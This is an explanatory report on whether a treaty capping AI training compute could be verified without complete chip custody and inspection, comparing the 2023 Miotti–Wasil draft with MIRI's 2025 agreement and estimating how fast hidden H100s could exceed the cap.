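# Can a treaty capping AI training compute work without complete custody and inspection of chips?

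## What is a compute cap, and what would complete custody and inspection mean?

A compute cap is a legal limit on the total computation that anyone may use to train an artificial intelligence (AI) system. Researchers and campaigners have drafted several international treaties around such a limit because they fear that far more capable systems could cause large-scale harm that no country could prevent by regulating only its own companies. A cap is harder to check than to write into a treaty, because the forbidden training would take place inside data centres, on chips that also do a great deal of permitted work, and the state with the most to gain from cheating may also control access to those data centres.

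### Training, and how to count it

A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. To train one, a developer feeds it text split into tokens (words or pieces of words), has it predict each next token, measures the error, and adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce that error. This phase, called pre-training, covers trillions of tokens. Post-training, which is usually shorter, then turns the raw predictor into something useful. Running the finished model is called inference.

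Anyone who knows a model's size and the amount of its training text can estimate the computation in pre-training. Each token costs about two arithmetic operations per parameter on the way through the model, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters costs about four more. So:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The result is in floating-point operations (FLOP), the unit most caps use to limit the size of a training run. If a model uses only a fraction of its parameters on each token, only that fraction counts. FLOP/s is the number of these operations a chip or data centre performs per second, so a cap in FLOP/s limits the size of the machine instead.

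By the formula, training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens of text takes 6 × 10^11 × 10^13, or 6 × 10^24, FLOP. Nvidia's H100, a data-centre chip commonly used as the unit for comparing others (hence "H100-equivalent"), can perform roughly 10^15 FLOP/s at the precision common in training, though a long run might get 40% of that in practice. At that rate, a single H100 would need about 475 years to finish the training, and 10,000 would need about 17 days.

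That arithmetic is why training takes so many AI chips, meaning processors built mainly to train or run AI models. The chips also have to exchange results constantly while they work, so developers usually pack them into large data centres with very fast links between them. MIRI's *Summary* of research on verification gives efficiency as the reason for this clustering, and efficiency is not necessity: a developer who wanted to avoid attention could spread a run over several smaller sites and accept some loss of speed. (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that warns of human extinction from advanced AI.)

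### Why limit computation, of all things?

The drafters worry about what a model can do, but nobody can test a model's abilities before it exists, and the tests are still poor afterwards. A developer can, however, calculate the compute for a planned training run in advance, and a regulator can check the plan against the number of chips and days. The most capable systems also tend to be those with the largest training runs, which, in MIRI's words, makes training compute "a useful, though imperfect, proxy". Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, the longer study behind MIRI's summary, suggest that an ideal agreement might require a safety case, a structured argument that a particular system is safe to build. They use pre-training compute instead because the understanding of AI safety is too undeveloped to say much about such cases.

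Capping compute is also attractive because computation needs scarce hardware. Anyone can copy an algorithm or a data set, but advanced AI chips depend on a few companies, so a regulator has few places to oversee. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) points out that the Taiwanese firm TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, that three companies make the high-bandwidth memory these chips need, and that only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes the lithography machines for the most advanced production.

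According to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), OpenAI's leadership suggested a different measure on 30 November. Developers would agree on thresholds and test models against them using perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts the next piece of text, together with other evaluations. Perplexity probably tracks a model's ability more closely than a count of operations does. But someone has to run the model to get the score, so a government that suspects a rival of hiding a model cannot use this measure, though it can at least look for chips.

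As algorithms improve, the same ability takes less computation, so a fixed cap gradually allows what its drafters meant to stop. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that the cap must come down over time. Scher and Thiergart add that pre-training may not remain the right thing to count, and that future agreements may have to cover post-training or inference.

### Caps, reporting thresholds and the present state of the law

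A compute cap prohibits training runs above a set number of FLOP, but some laws use such a number only to trigger extra duties. Under the European Union's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must then notify the European Commission and take on duties such as evaluating the model and reporting serious incidents, but may still train and sell it. The model in the worked example falls below that threshold. Doubling both its parameters and its training text would bring it to 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP, which would trigger these duties under the AI Act but would be illegal under a cap of 10^25 FLOP.

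Some of the draft treaties set two compute thresholds, a lower one that triggers monitoring or licensing and a higher one that nobody may exceed. The prohibition thresholds that Koopmanschap and Barten collected range from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP, a thousandfold difference.

A treaty cap also needs more checking than a reporting threshold. A reporting threshold can rely on what companies declare, because the regulator can take them to court and they have a good deal to lose. A treaty has to work even if a government has decided to cheat and has an intelligence service to help it. Scher and Thiergart treat this kind of sophisticated, well-resourced opponent as the main threat.

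No treaty capping training compute is in force as of early December 2026. Governments have mostly agreed to talk. In September the United States and China agreed to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). On 20 November, after returning from a meeting with Xi Jinping, Donald Trump announced "joint guardrails" on AI, but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) gives no content or timetable for them. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, gave more detail on weapons, though not on training. He said the two leaders had agreed that no major military operation should start without a human involved, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. A France-led declaration, whose signatories include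 Japan, Norway, Anthropic and OpenAI, is non-binding and covers risk assessment, responsibility and the sharing of warnings, according to Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?*.

### Rule, verification, response

People who call a treaty "enforceable" or "toothless" often conflate its rule, its verification, and the response to violations. The rule is what the parties promise, for instance that nobody will train a system with more than 10^25 FLOP. Verification is how they check whether the others are keeping that promise. Scher and Thiergart define verification mechanisms as processes or tools that give one party "greater confidence" that another is complying, typically by detecting violations. This confidence comes in degrees and need not reach certainty. The response is what the other parties do once they believe someone has broken the rule.

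Suppose inspectors find 5,000 AI chips in a warehouse that the host government never reported. Finding them is verification. Whether the host has broken the treaty depends on its rules. A cap on training alone is not broken until somebody starts a large enough run, but if the treaty also requires states to declare their chips, the undeclared chips are already a violation. The other parties must then choose a response, which could be cutting off chip sales, restarting their own training programmes or doing nothing. A treaty will do little to deter a cheater who expects either to stay hidden or to face no consequences.

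Most of the technical literature covers only verification. Koopmanschap and Barten say they do not specify how to respond to a detected violation or assess legal, commercial or sovereignty obstacles.

### Custody, inspection and the view from outside

Custody here means a continuous record of where each chip is and who holds it, from the factory to its destruction. Keeping the record continuous is the hard part. If a crate of chips is unrecorded for a month between an airport and a data centre, custody has failed for that month, and someone has to establish that the chips that arrived are the ones that left.

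Inspection is a right for outsiders to enter a site and examine its chips, records or workloads. As MIRI describes it, international inspectors would count chips, look for signs of tampering, audit the site's security and install cameras to monitor the site after they leave. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of possible controls, rates physical inspection as usable today but describes it as labour-intensive and unable to provide continuous monitoring.

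Custody records show where chips are, and inspection is meant to show what they are doing. Most chips that can run a model can also train one, so if a government claims that the 20,000 chips in a particular building only run models for users, even a perfect custody record could not disprove it. Testing the claim requires chip-use verification, which means methods that show what kind of work known chips are doing. These methods help only at a declared site, a facility whose chips the state has reported under the treaty, because inspectors have no access to undeclared sites or their logs.

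States can monitor one another without permission through their own satellites, signals interception and other remote sensing, which arms-control treaties since the Cold War have called national technical means. A satellite can photograph a building and its cooling equipment in any country. Aircraft capture more detail, but as Koopmanschap and Barten note, the country below can close its airspace to them. Photographs of a building's exterior cannot reliably show whether a training run inside is permitted or forbidden.

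The usual model for combining such tools is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* lists the agency's methods as accounting for declared material, on-site inspection, remote surveillance, environmental sampling and satellite imagery. Most of these carry over to chips reasonably well, but environmental sampling has no obvious counterpart because a finished training run leaves no residue around the building to sample.

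### What complete success would look like

The following sections use a framework from Koopmanschap and Barten of the Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit. They start from the principle that any computing capacity large enough to break the agreement must be under control, and derive three tasks from it: stopping the misuse of known chips, keeping new chips from escaping monitoring, and finding hidden capacity that already exists.

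Misuse is stopped when no monitored facility breaks the rule. In the full version, every relevant chip is in a monitored facility. Inspectors have continuing physical access, tamper-proof cameras run, and instruments measure power and network traffic. Devices on the chips report their activity, and verifiers rerun samples of the declared work to check that the results match. If doubt remains, the operators switch the chips off and the inspectors confirm that they stay off. Koopmanschap and Barten think this regime is technically sufficient, mainly because the chips can be switched off as a last resort. Their argument is sound if we assume, as they do, that the host government lets the inspectors stay when they ask for the shutdown.

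Monitoring new chips means following each one from fabrication through testing and packaging to installation at a monitored site. The regime bars transfers to anywhere else by default and halts production at any factory that outsiders cannot track. As a fallback, the parties could stop making the chips altogether, since so few factories produce them.

Finding hidden capacity succeeds when inspectors know of every facility above the threshold. They cannot fall back on having hidden chips switched off, because they do not know where the chips are. Koopmanschap and Barten judge this the first task to become unmanageable as the cap falls and smaller sites begin to matter. If tracking ensures that no new chips can be diverted, the hidden stock cannot grow, and the parties need to search for it only once, when the treaty begins. Otherwise, they have to keep searching for as long as chips are being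 diverted.

Doing one task well does not make up for neglecting another. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a way to record all traffic into and out of a declared cluster, so that its owner can later prove what ran there, but it does not cover preventing undeclared computing. A state could also cheat by combining undeclared and declared computing. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) considers a state that does forbidden research in a small secret data centre and then uses the results for larger-scale training on its big monitored clusters.

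Complete success, then, would mean that the parties could account at any time for every AI chip that matters, its location and its work, with no capable cluster outside the account. Scher and Thiergart describe a version of this for a single data centre, which they call compute accounting: the operator shows that too few unexplained chip-hours remain for a violation. Extended to the whole world, the test is a sum:

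unexplained work on declared chips + possible work on diverted new chips + possible work on hidden old chips < the cap

The terms should be added together because chips at different sites can work on a single training run. Under a cap of 10^25 FLOP, gaps of 3, 4 and 5 × 10^24 FLOP are each too small for a violation, but they total 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, which is enough for one if the cheater could pool them without loss. Slow links between sites would waste some of that compute, so the sum overestimates what the cheater could use.

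Taken literally, complete custody and inspection would make all three terms zero. The cap requires only that the total stay below the limit, and a few hundred stray chips might be compatible with that. How many would be compatible depends on how long they run undetected, because even a few chips will exceed any fixed limit if they run long enough.

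## What do the draft treaties require, and what do they leave blank?

Most people who propose a compute cap leave the legal text to others, but at least two groups have drafted it. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023) has fourteen short articles, modelled partly on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) has fifteen much longer articles, with a commentary on each. Superintelligence here means AI substantially smarter than people at every cognitive task. The second group works at MIRI, which was still presenting that text as its example of an agreement in May 2026.

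Scher and colleagues count their draft treaty among several plans for holding back superintelligence, including Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* and *Toward a global regime for compute governance* by Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues. A treaty also has to specify details that a policy proposal can omit, such as who must report what, to whom and by when. Both draft treaties set the ban at 10^24 FLOP, the bottom of the range that Koopmanschap and Barten found in such proposals, but they differ on nearly everything a government would need to check compliance.

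### The 2023 draft

Miotti and Wasil set two limits. States must prohibit developing, deploying, transferring, possessing or using any AI system above the "Moratorium Threshold" of 10^24 FLOP, whether for civilian or military purposes. Between that and a "Danger Threshold" of 10^21 FLOP, states must require developers and users to show that they follow safeguards such as information security, risk assessment and outside audits. The lower limit is so low that a single H100, at the working rate used earlier, would pass it in about a month.

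The authors revised the paper in September 2025 but apparently did not change the treaty. Its articles match the ones Wasil posted when the draft was new, in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, including a misprint of "FLIP" for "FLOP" in Article XI. In that post he asked for follow-up work to strengthen the treaty and describe the compute limits in more detail.

Article I defines FLOP as single-precision operations, meaning arithmetic on 32-bit numbers. Developers now do most training arithmetic with 16-bit or even 8-bit numbers because the chips run faster that way. Read literally, the definition would leave nearly all of a modern training run uncounted. A government accused of cheating could argue for that reading, though a court or conference would probably reject it.

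The ban on possession, by contrast, is too broad for any state to enforce. According to Scher and colleagues, between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025, and developers had openly released the weights (the trained parameters) of many of them. Anyone who had downloaded one would possess a banned system. Scher and colleagues think it is infeasible to stop people from using these models, and propose limiting further training of them instead.

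Article V covers monitoring in four brief paragraphs. States commit to building whatever infrastructure enforcement requires. They also commit to telling "relevant international authorities" where they keep "large concentrations" of advanced hardware, and how much there is. They recognise that this reporting must allow others to verify the declared hardware comprehensively and to detect secret sites. Finally, they recognise the need for a protocol on investigations by independent evaluators, and commit to negotiating one in good faith.

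The treaty sets no minimum size for a "large concentration". It defines "advanced hardware" as chips that can be used to build systems above the Danger Threshold, but almost any AI chip can do that if it runs for long enough. It sets no deadline for the first report and does not require updates. A government could report only sites with more than 10,000 H100s and claim to have complied, although a site of that size could reach 10^24 FLOP in about three days. The treaty also has no rules on moving, selling or making chips, so it does not provide for custody.

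The "relevant international authorities" do not exist yet either. Article VI commits states to good-faith talks on creating an agency that would verify compliance, adjust both thresholds and research powerful AI systems. Until then, the parties would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the Moratorium Threshold, but the draft has no voting rule for changing it. The missing agency also weakens the whistleblower clause. The draft defines a whistleblower as someone who reports either to a trusted international agency or to the state where the dangerous work is going on, and reporting to that state is useless if it is running the secret project.

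Earlier that autumn, Miotti (2023), in *Taking control*, had paired the cap with a Multinational AGI Consortium, a secure international institution that would research advanced AI. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI at roughly human level across many kinds of task.) The treaty does not mention the consortium. In a discussion of *International treaty for global compute caps*, a reader noticed the omission and argued against exempting any such body from the cap, saying that nobody knows how to build AGI safely. The treaty still leaves open whether its future agency could train above the cap, because the ban binds states and the agency is meant to research powerful systems.

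The closing articles are more definite. The treaty enters into force 60 days after the second state ratifies it, even if neither state has an AI industry. A party may leave on six months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. If a party suspects that somebody is developing a highly dangerous system, it must report this to the UN Security Council, where the United States and China each hold a veto.

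### The MIRI agreement

Scher and colleagues use the same threshold for training runs. States may not permit any training run above 10^24 FLOP, or any post-training run above 10^23. The post-training limit is meant to stop owners of existing models from continuing to improve them. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP need prior approval. The state submits the training code, the training data and an estimate of the compute, and on-site inspectors from both the United States and China must agree in writing. The developer may use only techniques on an approved list. Below 10^22 FLOP, anyone may train without oversight.

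The drafters call their numbers best guesses. They set the cap slightly below the most capable models of August 2025 to leave a margin for better algorithms, which have historically cut the compute needed for a given ability to about a third each year. At that pace, after two years a run at the cap would produce a model as capable as one that takes 9 × 10^24 FLOP now. They therefore also restrict research into more efficient training, and in an emergency they let the head of the treaty's technical body lower the thresholds immediately for up to thirty days. Miotti and Wasil define "algorithmic improvement" in the first article of their draft but attach no obligation to it.

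The agreement's most useful definition is "covered chip cluster", because it replaces "large concentrations" with a figure. The term means any set of AI chips, or any networked cluster, with a capacity of more than 16 H100-equivalents. Chips count as networked if they are in the same place, if the links between machines carry more than 25 gigabits per second in total, or if they work on a job together. Three ordinary eight-chip H100 servers in one building are therefore a covered cluster, but two are not, because they hold exactly 16 chips. The drafters chose this figure partly because 16 H100s would need about two years to reach the cap, and partly because smaller clusters would be harder to find.

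Each state has 120 days from entry into force to locate its covered clusters, move them into declared sites and submit a register. The register gives the location, type and quantity of the chips, their serial numbers where available, and how they are connected. States must update it at least every 90 days. They must also give 14 days' notice before moving AI chips, at home or abroad, and wait for the technical body to approve the transfer. Inspectors may watch the transfer. A broken or surplus chip counts as a working one until the technical body certifies its destruction.

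This is custody in the sense used earlier, and it also covers new AI chips. The agreement's technical body coordinates the monitoring of these chips from fabrication to installation in a declared site. If it cannot track a factory's output, the factory must stop making AI chips. Sales to states outside the agreement are refused by default.

At declared sites, states accept continuous on-site verification. Scher and colleagues let the technical body choose the methods from a list much like the one in Koopmanschap and Barten's full regime. If current methods cannot give enough assurance about some hardware, the default is that the operator must switch it off and inspectors must keep checking that it stays off.

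The agreement provides for challenge inspections of sites that a state has not declared, and for a series of responses to violations, from sanctions up to military force. A state that wants to withdraw must give twelve months' notice and, during that time, either place its covered clusters and chip-making equipment under control approved by the treaty's Executive Council or permanently disable them. The drafters say these withdrawal terms go beyond what they readily found in earlier treaties, and they concede that such barriers are hard to maintain in practice, as North Korea showed when it left the NPT.

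For all this detail, the drafters mark a number of places, most of them in square brackets, where an annex would have to supply what the articles lack:

- a precise definition of an AI chip, and a full list of the equipment used to make one;
- details of how the technical body would monitor approved training runs;
- approved methods for destroying chips;
- which factories, hardware and production steps count for monitoring, and how anyone would monitor them;
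- how states would support research into better verification.

### The same agreement under a different institution

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* is on the website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It has the same thresholds, cluster size and 120-day register as the previous draft, but the institution that runs the treaty is quite different.

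In the version by Scher and colleagues, the Executive Council initially has two members, the United States and China. It acts by consensus, and each member can veto the technical body's decisions. The *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* version creates an International Superintelligence Agency with a fifteen-seat council. Five seats go to the permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten to elected states. The council takes most decisions by simple majority. All parties also meet in a conference where each has one vote.

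The change also affects the working rules. Under the website text, if the agency does not answer a request to train between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP within 30 days, the run may go ahead, although the agency can extend the period. Scher and colleagues do not treat silence as approval. The website text lets the agency monitor chip transfers but does not require its consent for each one. It also has the agency keep information about declared runs to itself unless it finds a violation, whereas Scher and colleagues would share everything with the American and Chinese governments so that each can reach its own judgement. A smaller state would probably prefer the website version, while the two states with the most chips would have more reason to sign the version by Scher and colleagues.

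| | Miotti and Wasil | Scher and colleagues | *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban | Systems above 10^24 FLOP | Training runs above 10^24 FLOP | Training runs above 10^24 FLOP |
| Separate limit on post-training | None | 10^23 FLOP | 10^23 FLOP |
| Controlled range | 10^21 to 10^24 FLOP | 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP |
| Control in that range | National regulation | Written approval by US and Chinese inspectors | Agency approval, assumed after 30 days' silence |
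| Hardware that states must declare | "Large concentrations" | Clusters above 16 H100-equivalents | Clusters above 16 H100-equivalents |

On the provisions that matter for enforcement, the 2023 and 2025 drafts compare as follows.

| | Miotti and Wasil | Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Definitions | FLOP defined, but as 32-bit operations only; no size for a "large concentration" | Cluster and H100-equivalent defined; AI chip left partly to an annex |
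| Declaration | Self-reporting, with no deadline | Register within 120 days, updated at least every 90 |
| Custody | None | Notice and approval of transfers; factory monitoring, with methods left to an annex |
| Inspection | Protocol to be negotiated | Continuous at declared sites; challenge inspections elsewhere |
| Agency | To be negotiated | Technical body under a US–Chinese council |
| Response | Report to the Security Council; settle disputes peacefully | Sanctions, surrender of hardware and, as a last resort, force |
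| Withdrawal | Six months' notice | Twelve months' notice and loss of AI hardware |

### Should a treaty settle the details at all?

Scher and colleagues defend the blanks in their draft by pointing to the NPT, which left inspection procedures to safeguards agreements that each country later negotiated with the IAEA. They say they included numbers mainly to make their draft concrete, and that a real treaty might well leave them out.

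Leaving chip definitions and inspection methods to a technical body that can revise its rules in weeks seems better than sending them back to national parliaments. Treaties are hard to change, and as Scher and colleagues point out, no one has ever amended the NPT. If its drafters had listed approved cameras and seals in 1968, inspectors might still be arguing over the list. AI hardware changes much faster than nuclear reactors do. A treaty that named the chips of 2025 would not cover those of 2028, and one that prescribed a single method of checking chips would invite cheaters to design around it.

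The NPT, however, left much less open than the comparison suggests. Article III requires every party without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards and names the IAEA as the inspector. The original parties had to open talks within 180 days of the treaty's entry into force and have an agreement in force within eighteen months of starting them. The treaty left the inspection procedures to those talks. The IAEA had by then existed for over a decade, and the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* draft acknowledges in a footnote that AI has no such body.

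Miotti and Wasil specify none of those things. Their inspection clauses instead resemble Article VI of the NPT, in which the parties undertake to pursue negotiations in good faith towards ending the nuclear arms race and towards disarmament. More than fifty years later, the nuclear-armed parties still have their weapons, and the others have found it very hard to show that any particular government breached the article. Because a duty to negotiate does not oblige anyone to agree, a state that wanted no inspectors could attend every meeting under the 2023 draft, object to each proposed protocol, and still comply with the treaty.

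The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 is a closer precedent than the NPT, because Scher and colleagues expect the United States and China to check each other much as the United States and the Soviet Union did under it. Its negotiators also kept the technical detail out of the main articles, but they put it in an inspection protocol that accompanied the treaty. One section described how inspectors could monitor the perimeter and gates of a former missile factory, weighing and sometimes X-raying vehicles as they left. Both governments therefore knew what they were accepting when they signed. The INF Treaty is a precedent for putting detail in an annex, but not for bringing a treaty into force with the annex still blank.

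Scher and colleagues may not disagree. In an appendix they sketch a staged route to their agreement, which they present as one possible path, not a recommendation. The two governments would first exchange confidential information about data centres and give notice of large training runs. They would then establish and test protocols for checking chip use before bringing the full agreement into force. This would let negotiators write most of the annexes from experience before the cap became binding. Miotti and Wasil have the cap bind first and leave talks on checking it for later, so each state would have to give up its largest training runs with only a promise to discuss how to verify that the others had done the same.

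### Which blanks are harmless, and which are not

The effect of a blank depends on what the treaty allows until it is filled. If the dangerous activity can continue in the meantime, a government gains by stalling over the annex. A default that stops the activity removes that incentive, because a government that stalls then only hurts itself.

By that test, deferring several items in the MIRI agreement is ordinary drafting practice. The agreement can start without an approved method of destroying chips, since every chip counts as working until someone certifies its destruction. The missing details on monitoring approved runs are also tolerable, because runs in that range need written approval, which inspectors can withhold if they feel unable to monitor them. The list of verification methods, which looks like a larger gap, is open more because the technology is immature than because the drafting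 was careless, and the power-off rule applies in the meantime.

The power-off rule also has a weakness in the articles rather than the annexes. The technical body decides when verification has failed, and the United States and China can each veto its decisions. As written, either country could block a finding that its own chips must be powered off. A council that votes by majority, as proposed on the book's website, would remove that veto, but a government with most of the world's AI chips might then refuse to join.

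The missing definition of an AI chip is more serious, because other provisions depend on it. A factory must stop producing AI chips if nobody can track them, but a manufacturer could say that its new processor is for graphics or scientific simulation, and the articles alone would not settle the dispute. Scher and colleagues reduce this problem at data centres by counting the total capacity of a networked cluster, whatever its chips are called. That does not help at factories or customs, where the chips are not yet in a cluster. Scher and colleagues also supply most of what a definition would need. They note that today's AI chips are recognisable by their large high-bandwidth memory and their circuits for multiplying matrices, and they measure clusters in Total Processing Performance, a standard score on which an H100 rates 15,840. The drafters could have set a provisional limit on that scale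 and left the technical body to revise it.

Production monitoring needs the same treatment, since the annex is to define both the factories and the methods. The default prohibits chip production without tracking. Taken literally, it would close the world's AI chip factories on the day the agreement entered into force, because no monitoring methods would exist yet. Governments would be under great pressure to waive the rule. A minimum procedure, with counts of finished chips and inspectors at the few plants involved, would make the default credible.

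Both versions of the MIRI agreement limit individual training runs, and the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* text has no rule that adds together successive runs on the same model. No list of annexes mentions this gap. A developer could put one model through 120 runs of 9 × 10^21 FLOP each, for a total of about 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP, which is above the cap, although no single run would be large enough to report. Inspectors would surely object, but they would have to argue from the treaty's purpose. One more sentence could close the gap by counting all the training that went into a model. Miotti and Wasil's threshold is better in this respect because it applies to the compute required to develop a system.

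The website text has the better rule for counting operations. It counts the total operations in the number format the developer used or the 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher, so a developer gains nothing by switching to 8-bit arithmetic. Adopting this definition would close the 2023 draft's strangest loophole.

Better definitions would not make the 2023 draft enforceable. If a government reported two large data centres and trained a forbidden model in a third, it would break the cap, but the other parties would have to prove that from outside. Failing to report the third site is not clearly a breach, because the draft doesn't specify how large a "large concentration" is. Refusing inspectors is not clearly a breach either, because the draft has no protocol for admitting them. The other parties could complain to the Security Council, but if the government is American or Chinese, it could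 veto the resolution. Under the MIRI agreement, the other parties would only have to show that the third site holds more than 16 H100-equivalents, not what the chips have computed.

That advantage depends on the register, which takes time to compile. For up to 120 days after the treaty enters into force, a state may lawfully have unlisted clusters, so finding one does not prove a violation. Scher and colleagues think authorities could locate large sites within days or weeks. They discuss a staged alternative in which states would declare every data centre above 100,000 H100-equivalents in the first 10 days and those above 10,000 in the next 30, but they worry that stages would give states more opportunity to hide chips. Setting a short deadline for only the largest sites, and keeping the 120-day limit for the rest, would avoid most of that risk. *Article V Chip Consolidation*, a commentary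 on the book's website, also says that checks on large sites should be straightforward, because intelligence agencies probably know where they are. For smaller sites, the international agency would oversee the host government's own search, so those entries in the register depend much more on the host's honesty.

The last important blank is who must join before anyone is bound. The fifteen articles of the MIRI agreement contain no clause on ratification or entry into force, although its 120-day deadlines run from the date the agreement takes effect. Negotiators usually add such clauses near the end, but this one matters because a cap that binds before the states with the chips and the factories have joined would restrain only the parties that signed first. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, it would gain perhaps six months before the nearest Chinese company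 caught up, and that a US–Chinese agreement without global enforcement would last a couple of years before the next developer caught up. The 2023 draft requires two ratifications, which is far too few unless the treaty names the two states.

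## How much forbidden training could undeclared chips do?

A government that kept some of its AI chips off the register could use them to break the cap. How quickly it could do so follows from one formula:

total FLOP = number of chips × peak rate per chip × utilisation × time

The peak rate is the speed on the manufacturer's data sheet. Utilisation is the share of that speed a real training run achieves, since chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for one another. An H100 peaks at about 1.98 × 10^15 FLOP/s in 8-bit arithmetic. At 50% utilisation, which Scher and colleagues call realistic but optimistic, it delivers 9.9 × 10^14 FLOP/s. That is about two and a half times its speed in 16-bit arithmetic at 40% utilisation, so the times below are close to the shortest a cheater with H100s could achieve.

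| Hidden H100s | Time to 10^22 FLOP | Time to 10^24 | Time to 10^25 | Time to 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 7 days | 2 years | 20 years | 200 years |
| 100 | 28 hours | 117 days | 3 years | 32 years |
| 1,000 | 3 hours | 12 days | 117 days | 3 years |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 28 hours | 12 days | 117 days |

*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) puts the training compute of the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 at 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP and cites an estimate of 6.6 × 10^25 for OpenAI's GPT-5. Ten thousand hidden H100s could match DeepSeek-V3's training compute in about four days and GPT-5's in about eleven weeks. Koopmanschap and Barten count hundreds of thousands to millions of chips with no known owner, and ten thousand would be a small part of that total.

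Training compute is proportional to the number of chips multiplied by time, so a government with few chips could compensate by training for longer. But a run that takes too long will be overtaken by one that starts later with better chips and methods. Rahman, who works at MIRI, borrows a rule that the longest run worth starting lasts 1 / (g_H + g_S + g_I) years, where the terms are the continuous yearly growth rates of hardware efficiency, software efficiency and spending. At today's rates, that is about four and a half months, in which 16 H100s would reach only a fifth of the 10^24 FLOP cap. Rahman assumes that under a treaty these rates would be 6%, 50% and 3%. The limit then rises to about two years, just long enough for 16 H100s to reach the cap. A treaty that slows AI progress therefore makes slow, small-scale cheating more worthwhile than it is now.

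### Why the MIRI draft stops at 16 chips

Scher and colleagues set their limit on undeclared clusters at 16 H100s after considering how long training on them would take. A cluster of that size passes 10^22 FLOP, where their agreement starts to require approval, in 7.3 days. They accept that an undeclared cluster could cross this threshold because models of that scale have so far looked harmless. Reaching 10^24 FLOP, where training is banned, would take two years, which they call somewhat impractical. Sixteen H100s also cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few hobbyists would exceed the limit by accident.

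A lower limit would leave more margin, but governments would have to find smaller sites. The drafters think sites with 100,000 chips are easy to find and those with 10,000 probably are too. They are unsure about sites with 1,000, and they expect sites with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. They are not confident that a limit of 16 chips could be enforced, but they say it might still have to drop to eight.

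The two-year margin depends on two assumptions that both look doubtful: that training a forbidden ability will keep taking about as much computation as it does now, and that small clusters will not work together.

### Better algorithms use up the margin

If the computation needed to reach a given ability falls by a factor of r each year, then after n years a job that took 16 chips 730 days would take them 730 / r^n days. After two years, the job would take 81 days if r is 3 and 20 days if r is 6.

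The usual historical figure comes from Ho and colleagues (2024), who found that the pre-training compute needed for a given ability fell about threefold a year from 2012 to 2023. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives their result as a halving every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months, or a yearly fall of between 1.8 and 6.3 times. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which cites a 2024 study, gives a range of two to six times a year, probably the same interval rounded.

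Several newer estimates are higher. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) covers models from 2023 to 2025, includes post-training, and estimates yearly progress at 16 to 60 times. Part of that may not be progress in training, because many recent models work through a problem at length before answering, which improves their results by using more compute at run time, and some developers may have tuned their models to the tests. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) checks progress more directly by looking for models that match an older model's ability with less compute. The reductions range from twofold to 400-fold, with a median of about tenfold a year, but the paper calls the method quite unreliable because it has so few cases. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, from the research institute Epoch AI, also estimates that the compute needed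 falls severalfold a year, possibly tenfold or more. It warns that relaxing some of the statistical assumptions could change certain estimates by almost a factor of ten.

| Source of the rate | Yearly fall in compute needed | Two-year job on 16 chips, after two years of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman's assumption for a world under a treaty | 1.5 times | 324 days |
| Ho and colleagues, 2012–2023 | about 3 times | 81 days |
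| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, median | about 10 times | 7 days |
| MIRI, 2023–2025 | 16 to 60 times | 3 days to 5 hours |

Tadepalli's own figure, from October 2026, pools four estimates and is about 2.5 times a year, with a range from 1.5 to 7.5. It mostly measures the computation needed to run a model of fixed ability, so it does not settle the dispute about training, but it suggests that the highest numbers need more support before anyone designs a treaty around them.

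A single yearly rate may be the wrong way to describe algorithmic progress. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that the gains depend heavily on the size of the run. It suggests that the gain for runs of 10^16 FLOP could be as little as 20-fold, compared with an estimated 22,000-fold gain over a decade. The runs that matter for a treaty are at least a million times larger, so the low figure is little reassurance. The same paper traces 72% of the measured gains at 2023 scale (on a logarithmic measure) to the switch from the LSTM, an older neural network design, to the transformer. Progress of that kind comes in jumps. Scher and colleagues also estimate that the transformer alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, nearly two years of average progress at once, and they worry that the next jump could come with little warning.

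Epoch AI also suggests that most of the improvement may come from better training data rather than new algorithms. In that case, a secret project could gain as much from a well-prepared data set as from a stolen algorithm, and a data set is easy to copy.

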